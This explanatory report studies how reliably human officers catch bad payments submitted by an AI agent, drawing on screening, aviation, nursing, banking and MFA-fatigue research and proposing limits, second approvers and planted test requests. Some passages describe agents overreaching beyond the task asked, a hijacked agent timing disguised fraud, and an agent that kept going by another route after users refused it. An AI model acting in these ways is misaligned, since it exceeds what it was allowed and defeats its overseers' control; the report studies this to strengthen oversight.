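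A break between screens seems to make people more likely to refuse a risky app. The odds of refusing were about twice as high when a day or more had passed since the last screen, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

Vance and colleagues also summarize an earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, which tested a situation much like an altered payment. People saw the same message many times in quick succession, and then its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Such rapid repetition is an extreme case, but an officer who approves a whole morning's payments in two minutes would come close to it.

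In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examined whether people who grow used to everyday notifications also respond less to a rare security warning that resembles them. If they do, the officer could pay less attention to an approval screen that looks like a calendar reminder, even before she has approved her first payment.

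### Checking an account number

The study closest to the officer's task concerned bank transfers. Many banks text the customer the details of a transfer and a code, which she types into the bank's website to confirm. If malicious software on her computer has changed the account number, the text shows the changed number. The phone therefore serves as the trusted device, but the check works only if she compares the number in the text with the one she intended before she copies the code.

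*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether users would notice altered account numbers before confirming a transfer. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the results. When half of the digits had changed, 21% of users failed to notice and confirmed the transfer. When only one of eight digits had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

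The first figure is probably more useful, though the second is more striking. Banks assign account numbers, so a thief can't choose to open an account that differs from Northfield Paper's by one digit. He would need about 10,000 tries to get an account that matches even four chosen digits. The number of an ordinary stolen account would differ from the right one in nearly every place, which the officer should find easier to spot than either change in the experiment. But the officer has to look up the correct number and can skip that step, whereas a customer who has just typed a transfer knows which account she meant.

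Alzomai and colleagues point out that one comparison is probably acceptable, but repeating it for every transfer is tedious and leads to apathy. They expected longer international account numbers to make this worse, and proposed having software do the comparison.

The earlier calculations about keys assumed that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the officer's key in a given year. If her miss rate is anywhere near the experiment's 21%, an attacker who controls the agent is more likely to succeed with a single false payment than with a year of trying to steal her key.

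### Following the machine

An agent that submits a payment is also recommending it, and people tend to follow a machine's recommendations even when better information is in front of them. This tendency is called *automation bias*. Skitka describes several experiments on it in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

In the first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters explained that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were.

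The aid gave no prompt during six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students did so even though they underestimated the aid, which was right 94% of the time. On average, they thought it was right only about 82% of the time. Telling an officer that the agent makes mistakes may therefore change her opinion of it without changing what she approves. The students who made the most mistakes tended to agree that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

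Overall, students who had the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An agent that prepares payments may likewise reduce the total number of errors while making the officer worse at catching the ones it introduces.

The flight task was much busier than approving invoices. The students had to steer constantly, which gave them a good reason not to look at the gauges. The officer can spend as long on each payment as her employer allows.

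### Whether a second person helps

If two officers each miss 21% of altered account numbers, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4.4% of them (0.21 × 0.21). This is the usual argument for a second approver, and it depends on independence as much as the calculation for stolen keys did.

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a second crew member reduced these errors. Its 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the display and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick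 reported the same result in a journal article in 2000.

The finding of "no significant difference" is unlikely to be just the result of a small sample. If a person working alone followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and a second person's mistakes were independent, a pair would follow only about 1.8. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. The second person might still have helped a little, but far less than if their mistakes had been independent.

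Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did training that told the students they must verify. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 instead of 3.84) but missed just as many unannounced events. Having two people search together for rare targets was also among the measures that Wolfe's group tried without success.

In both cases the two people worked side by side on the same task, so each could assume that the other was looking. Two officers who check a payment separately are in a different position, and hospitals have more experience with this difference than banks have reported.

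Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. In an *independent* check, she works out the right drug and dose from the prescription alone, then compares. In a *primed* check, her colleague tells her the answer first, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams, right?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, notes that real checks range from one kind to the other, so a completed form doesn't prove anybody checked independently. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip it.

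Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital. Nearly all of the double checks were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. For medicines that required a double check, checking was not associated with fewer errors. For other medicines, errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check. Nurses may have chosen to do so when they had more time or were being careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the check itself prevented errors. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

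Results from other hospital studies are mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found 11 missed doses among 260 double-checked prescriptions, and attributes a 30% lower risk of missing a dose to double-checking. But it cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works better than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the nurses' checks were independent.

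*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a staged exercise in which hospital staff had to give an opioid in a room with planted hazards. The median participant performed one of the seven items in a proper double check but found or avoided six of the eight hazards. People who skip the official procedure can still catch errors, so a company that measures only whether its officers followed the procedure could overestimate or underestimate how many errors they catch.

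A payment system can easily prime the second officer by accident, for example by showing "approved by first officer" on her screen before she has decided. The software can hide the first decision until she has made her own, but she may still assume that her colleague has checked the payment, because she knows it needs two signatures.

### Citibank's $900 million mistake

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, a cosmetics maker. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, most of which was the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment. The federal district court in New York that tried the case explained in detail how it happened.

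Citibank acted as the lenders' agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon wanted to pay the interest due up to that day. Citibank's loan software couldn't easily do this by itself. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account, called a *wash account*, so that it never left the bank.

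To divert the principal, they had to fill in three fields on the screen, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The bank's manual said so. The steps then went as follows:

1. A contractor in India entered the transaction. He filled in only the "principal" field, believing that this was enough.
2. A second contractor checked the entry. He believed the same thing.
3. A senior Citibank employee in Delaware reviewed it and gave the final approval. He also believed that the one field would keep the principal inside the bank.
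4. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but didn't say how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, staff would have expected that warning for a correct payment too.
5. The software paid the lenders the interest and the entire principal.

Staff discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 the district court ruled that they could keep it, because Revlon owed them the money and they had not known the payment was a mistake. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, but its decision did not depend on how the three approvals had failed.

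The court's findings don't really support treating the case as an example of rubber-stamping, though people sometimes cite it as one. The last approver checked that the field he thought mattered was filled in. All three approvers were wrong about what the software would do, and for the same reason, so the second and third checks added almost nothing.

Valid signatures from all three wouldn't have prevented it either. A screen showing the total leaving the bank would probably have helped, because a person who expects $7.8 million doesn't need much concentration to notice a sum more than 100 times as large.

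This is a single failure, and nobody knows how many mistakes the same three-person procedure had caught before, so we can't calculate a miss rate from it. It does show that three experienced approvers can all miss an error in a payment of this size without anyone being dishonest, and possibly without anyone being tired.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before it runs many commands or changes files. In 2026, when Anthropic introduced a mode in which software makes many of these decisions instead, it reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. The company worried that people who approve so many prompts stop paying attention.

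The 93% approval rate can't establish that users were rubber-stamping requests, though they may well have been. If 7% of the agent's requests were unwanted and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would be 93% and the miss rate zero. If 10% were unwanted and every refusal was justified, users would have caught seven out of ten, for a miss rate of 30%. If users refused only harmless requests, perhaps because they had changed their minds about the task, they would have missed every unwanted one. Someone would have to judge the individual requests to determine which of these happened.

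A 93% approval rate is rather low compared with the rate for payments. A finance officer who refused 7% of her payments would turn down about 175 a year, enough that her company would want to find out what was wrong with the agent requesting them.

Anthropic has also reported that experienced users more often let Claude Code work without asking for approval, but also interrupt it more often while it works. These users may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than simply become careless. This is a reasonable way to supervise changes to code on one's own computer, since a programmer can usually undo them, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, because the money may be gone by the time the officer steps in.

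Programmers also know better than payment approvers what to expect. A user who has just asked the agent to fix a bug has a fair idea of which commands it should run, while the payment officer sees an invoice she didn't ask for, emailed from outside the company.

Many companies ask staff to confirm a login by tapping a phone notification, which is closer to her situation. In one user study of these prompts, no participant noticed the signs that an attacker had triggered the request. The signs were subtle, and the participants were approving only a login, with no amount or payee that could have looked wrong.

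### From screening, nursing and banking to signing

None of these miss rates should be used directly in a calculation for the invoice company. The bank-transfer experiment is the closest match, because its users compared an account number on a separate device, but they were test subjects rather than finance staff. The hospital studies are useful mainly for the difference between independent and primed checks, which applies to any two people approving the same thing. The screening experiments involve a quite different skill.

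A finance officer who could lose her job is probably more careful than students and volunteers, who have little to lose. But radiologists and airport screeners have at least as much at stake, and they also miss more targets when targets are rare. Citibank's staff knew they were handling a loan of nearly $900 million when they approved the mistaken payment.

Signers may also do worse in practice than participants did in the experiments. The officer seldom finds out that she has missed something, so she can't learn from it. The researchers also planted faults according to a fixed plan or at random, while an attacker who controls the agent can choose when to make a fraudulent request and how to disguise it. For example, he can wait for the last afternoon before a holiday, imitate a supplier the company pays every week, and keep the amount close to the usual one.

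The attacker can also try again. Suppose the officer misses 21% of well-disguised fraudulent payments, and the agent submits one a day for five days. If she only declines the ones she notices, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%. If she halts all approvals the first time she notices one, the chance stays at 21%, because the attacker succeeds only if she misses the first payment.

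## Setting the number of requests and testing the approver

The invoice company can influence its officer's miss rate by changing how many payments it sends her and what she has to do to approve each one. It can compare the options in dollars, but only by assuming some rates that nobody has measured.

### What each policy loses in a year

In 250 working days, the agent pays 50,000 invoices. Assume that one payment in 1,000 is bad, through fraud or error, among large and small payments alike. The year then has 50 bad payments. On average, 2.5 of them are above $5,000 and 47.5 are smaller. Assume that the large ones average $50,000 and the small ones $500.

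Finally, assume the officer misses 40% of bad payments if she signs all 200 a day, and 10% if she signs only the ten large ones and spends twice as long on each. Her time costs $60 an hour.

| | She signs every payment | She signs only large payments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on large payments | 40% of $125,000 = $50,000 | 10% of $125,000 = $12,500 |
| Loss on small payments | 40% of $23,750 = $9,500 | All $23,750 |
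| Expected loss | $59,500 | $36,250 |
| Checking time per day | 200 × 1 minute | 10 × 2 minutes |
| Cost of that time per year | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $109,500 | $41,250 |

The second policy lets every small bad payment through and still loses less, because 84% of the money at risk is in the large payments. It remains better as long as she misses fewer than about 29% of the bad large payments, or about 65% if her time is counted.

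The same assumptions help to choose the limit. A two-minute check costs $2 and has a 90% chance of catching a bad payment, so it pays for itself on amounts above about $2,200. But if lowering the limit to $2,200 brought ten more requests a day, averaging $3,000, checking them would save $6,750 a year and cost $5,000 in time. This $1,750 gain would disappear if the extra work raised her miss rate on the large payments by just 1.4 percentage points.

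These averages describe ordinary fraud and error. A hijacked agent would choose payments that nobody checks, so the company depends on its cumulative limit to cap losses from those payments.

### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the miss rate falls from 40% to 10%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Another group saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions, and let through 46%.

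So reducing the number of requests didn't help by itself. But people who approved all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, so they had little time to get tired. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action their rate falls to 32%.

The three-week experiment with app permissions is better evidence that repetition matters. It also suggests that the 10% miss rate may be too low, because students whose screens never changed ended up missing 45% of risky apps. If the officer's miss rate on ten payments a day also rose to 45%, the company would lose $80,000 a year to bad payments.

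Asking officers which payments they want to see is probably a poor way to set the number of requests. People in a third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked another 31 such actions without a request. The company can likewise block anything no officer should ever approve. For example, the gate can refuse a payment to an account that isn't on the known list, without giving the officer an option to approve it.

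Too many requests can also lead people to abandon the control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The officer can't switch off the gate, but she can ask for a higher limit or leave her key on a server that signs for her.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off between fatigue and security across agent products. It found only one method claimed to do well on both, adjusting the checks to the risk of each action, and found no product that does this. A dollar limit is a crude version of that method.

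### What a second approver adds

If two officers each miss 20% of bad payments and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%.

Now suppose the second officer copies the first one's decision half the time. Out of 100 bad payments, the first officer misses 20. The second copies her on ten of those and checks the other ten properly, missing two, so together they miss 12%.

| Who checks large payments | Miss rate | Loss per year |
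|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | $25,000 |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 12% | $15,000 |
| Two, independently | 4% | $5,000 |

The second officer's time costs another $5,000 a year, so she is worth it unless she copies more than three quarters of the time. This assumes the first officer stays as careful as before. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and their individual miss rates rise to 45%, the pair is no better than one careful officer, even if neither copies.

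A second check also stops more good payments. If each officer wrongly refuses 1% of them, the number of large payments delayed by mistake rises from 25 a year to about 50. The company would also need a third officer to keep large payments going during holidays.

Hiding the first officer's approval until the second has decided should reduce copying. If it ended copying altogether, the miss rate in the example would fall from 12% to 4%. That figure is only a calculation, since nobody seems to have tested this in a payment system. The hospital studies give a reason to try it but don't show how much it would help.

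The drawback is that the officers can't discuss a doubtful payment until both have answered. If the gate sends them the request at the same time, the second will also spend time on payments that the first refuses. The gate should hide approvals but still show earlier refusals of the same invoice.

### Testing the officer with planted requests

Since real bad payments are too rare to reveal the officer's miss rate, the company can plant bad requests and count how many she approves:

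1. The director, who doesn't approve payments, writes a bad request, such as a Northfield Paper invoice with a changed account number.
2. He gives it to the gate as a test. The gate marks the request number as used, so it will refuse the payment whatever she decides.
3. The request appears on her device among the real ones and looks the same.
4. She approves it, refuses it or asks a question, and the gate logs her response.
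5. The gate immediately tells her that it was a test and whether she passed.

The officers and the agent must not have access to the list of tests. A hijacked agent that could read it would know when the officer was being careless. The false account can be one that the company owns under an unfamiliar number, so that the money stays in the company if the gate pays by mistake.

If the approver catches all 30 bad requests in a test, the company can say with 95% confidence only that her miss rate is below about 9.5%. At a miss rate of 9.5%, her chance of catching all 30 would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. After 100 tests without a miss, the limit falls to about 3%. If she misses three out of 30, her true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

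These figures apply only to bad requests like the planted ones. If the director always changes the account number, he doesn't learn whether the officer would notice a duplicate invoice. He should also count the good payments she refuses, because an officer who refused everything would also reject every planted request.

With 100 tests a year, about 98% of the bad requests she receives would be tests. She might come to treat a real fraud as just another test, so the gate has to show a message identifying each test immediately after she responds to it. If she refuses a suspicious payment and no message appears, she should assume it is a real fraud and halt approvals.

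The company should test the software as well. Tsipursky suggests a simulation in which the agent makes a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes one of its terms. The company checks whether the employee notices, whether the system cancels the old approval, and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened.

### Planted images at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger, psychologists at the University of Zurich, write that the screener gets a message if she finds the planted image, misses it, or raises an alarm when no image was planted. If she finds one, she has to examine the bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. Likewise, if the director makes a test by altering a genuine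 payment, the officer must decide on the genuine payment separately.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of results in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To check whether scores on planted images predicted detection of real prohibited items, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle such items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image score went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

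However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected smuggled items. They found 79% of those and a larger share of the planted ones. An officer who catches 90% of planted payments may therefore catch a smaller share of real frauds, especially if a thief disguises them better than the director disguises the planted ones.

Ranking people fairly also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. A company therefore shouldn't base an officer's bonus on 30 tests. Airports typically plant images in 1% to 4% of bags. If the company tested 4%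 of payments, an officer with 2,500 large payments a year would get 100 tests a year and need about two years to reach 214.

Planted images have other drawbacks:

- Many look artificial. An earlier study found that screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method.
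- People may remember them. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.
- A screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells her that it contains no planted image.

Airports also hope that planted images keep screeners alert by making threats seem less rare. The European data can't show whether this works, because there was no comparison group of screeners working without planted images.

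The company can avoid some of these problems by writing new tests from recent fraud attempts. It can also run a covert test by emailing a false invoice from outside, so that the agent has to process it before the officer sees it. The company still has to configure the gate to refuse payment on that invoice.

### Repeated prompts and number matching

An attacker who has stolen a password can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends an approval request to the owner's phone. In September 2022, an Uber contractor received a series of these requests and eventually accepted one, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022). The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and took information from a tool the finance team used to manage invoices.

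Weinert (2022), then in charge of identity security at Microsoft, reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. If every later request had the same chance, a user who received 100 requests would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

*Number matching* makes such accidents much less likely. The login screen shows a number that the user must type into the app on her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type. Microsoft began offering this as a preview in November 2021, ten months before the Uber attack, and later made it compulsory for push requests in its Authenticator app, as ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports.

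Weinert wrote that number matching, together with details of the app and location, eliminated these attacks in tests with customers. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and he didn't say how many customers or attacks the tests involved. The claim is plausible because a user can't easily type a number she has never seen.

Comparing numbers seems to work much less well than typing them. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) asked 65 people to approve a login only if the code on their phone matched the one on the login screen. Participants approved 97% of logins with matching codes and about 50% of those with mismatched codes. Half of the test logins were attacks, so the rarity of attacks can't explain the misses. However, the participants were only pretending to use their own accounts, and some said they weren't sure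 what to do when the codes differed.

Number matching takes the user a few seconds and requires her to see the login screen. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends it only as an interim measure for organizations that can't yet use phishing-resistant methods (*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, 2022). CISA warns elsewhere that number matching remains vulnerable to phishing, since an attacker can persuade the user to type the number from the attacker's own login attempt.

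Number matching would do little for payment approvals, because the agent starts each request, not the officer. If the officer's laptop showed a number next to a fraudulent payment, she could type it as easily as the number next to a genuine one. Typing a number would prevent approval by an accidental tap but wouldn't make her check the account.

### Typing, waiting and limiting repeats

Making the officer type part of the record at least forces her to look at that part. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on security dialogs. Some of the designs only highlighted the important information, while others temporarily blocked the risky choice. In the suspicious case, the software was labeled as coming from "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". According to lecture slides from Tufts University, all the designs worked well, and participants noticed the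 problem when they had to type the name. An officer who types ten amounts a day may still learn to do it without thinking.

Typing the amount also doesn't help if a thief has changed only the account number. Copying the account number from the screen doesn't help either, because the approver would copy the thief's number. She has to type it from another source, such as an old contract. The gate can check known suppliers' numbers against its own list, so typing is most useful for new accounts, when she has just confirmed the number by phone. If typing takes ten seconds per payment, it takes about seven hours a year for the ten large payments each day, or 139 hours for all 200.

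An enforced delay of ten seconds takes just as much of the officer's time, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Some of the designs in *Your Attention Please* used a delay to direct people's attention to the relevant text. But when Wolfe's group only slowed people down as they searched for rare targets, the searchers didn't find any more of them. If the screen only greys out the button, the officer may spend the delay reading her email. The delay is more likely to help if the screen shows the old and new account numbers one after the other during that time.

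Limiting repeat requests should reduce an attacker's chance of success, though there is little direct evidence on such limits. At a miss rate of 21%, cutting his attempts from five to two lowers that chance from 69% to 38%. The gate could allow one corrected request after a refusal and then require a person to investigate. Weinert recommends something similar for logins, where repeated requests can trigger a password change that stops the attacker from sending more. CISA advises companies to investigate refused requests, since a refusal may mean somebody has stolen the password.

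The gate should count attempts by supplier and account as well as by invoice. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee described refusing an agent several times, after which it continued with a different approach. An agent that can't get an invoice approved might similarly resubmit it under a new number.

A limit on requests can delay legitimate payments because of honest mistakes. If the officer refuses a payment because the order number is missing, and the corrected request has another small error, the supplier waits until somebody has investigated. A hijacked agent could also deliberately use up the attempts to block a supplier's payments.

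### Signs of rubber-stamping in the logs

The gate's logs can suggest when an officer has stopped reading, but every sign has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| She decides within two or three seconds | She read the invoice before opening the request, or it is the same rent as every month | Whether she opened the invoice, and whether the payment was routine |
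| She approves 20 payments in a few minutes | She sets aside time for approvals, or the bank's deadline was near | Whether she reviewed them earlier, and whether bursts always come before deadlines |
| She never refuses | She received no bad payments | Her results on planted requests |
| She never asks questions | She phones the supplier or talks to colleagues | Phone notes and email, or simply ask her |

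Decision times are especially hard to interpret. In the experiment by Jubur and colleagues, people took an average of 8.08 seconds to answer both genuine and fraudulent requests, although they approved half of the fraudulent ones. A long decision time doesn't prove that the officer was careful, since they may have opened the request and then done something else.

A lack of refusals over a short period means little. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and an officer signs ten a day, or 625 a quarter, there is a 54% chance that she will see no bad payments in a given quarter. Even a perfect officer would then have nothing to refuse.

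Even when the officer is approving without reading, the cause may be her workload. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If she approves requests in bursts at 4:50 p.m. every Friday because the bank's deadline is five o'clock, sending her the requests earlier may help more than a warning.

The logs are most useful for deciding when to test. The director can plant requests during the Friday rush and among the monthly payments that the approver accepts in two seconds, then compare her miss rate at those times with her miss rate at quieter times. He shouldn't set a target for decision times, because she could meet it by leaving the phone on her desk for 30 seconds before tapping "Approve".
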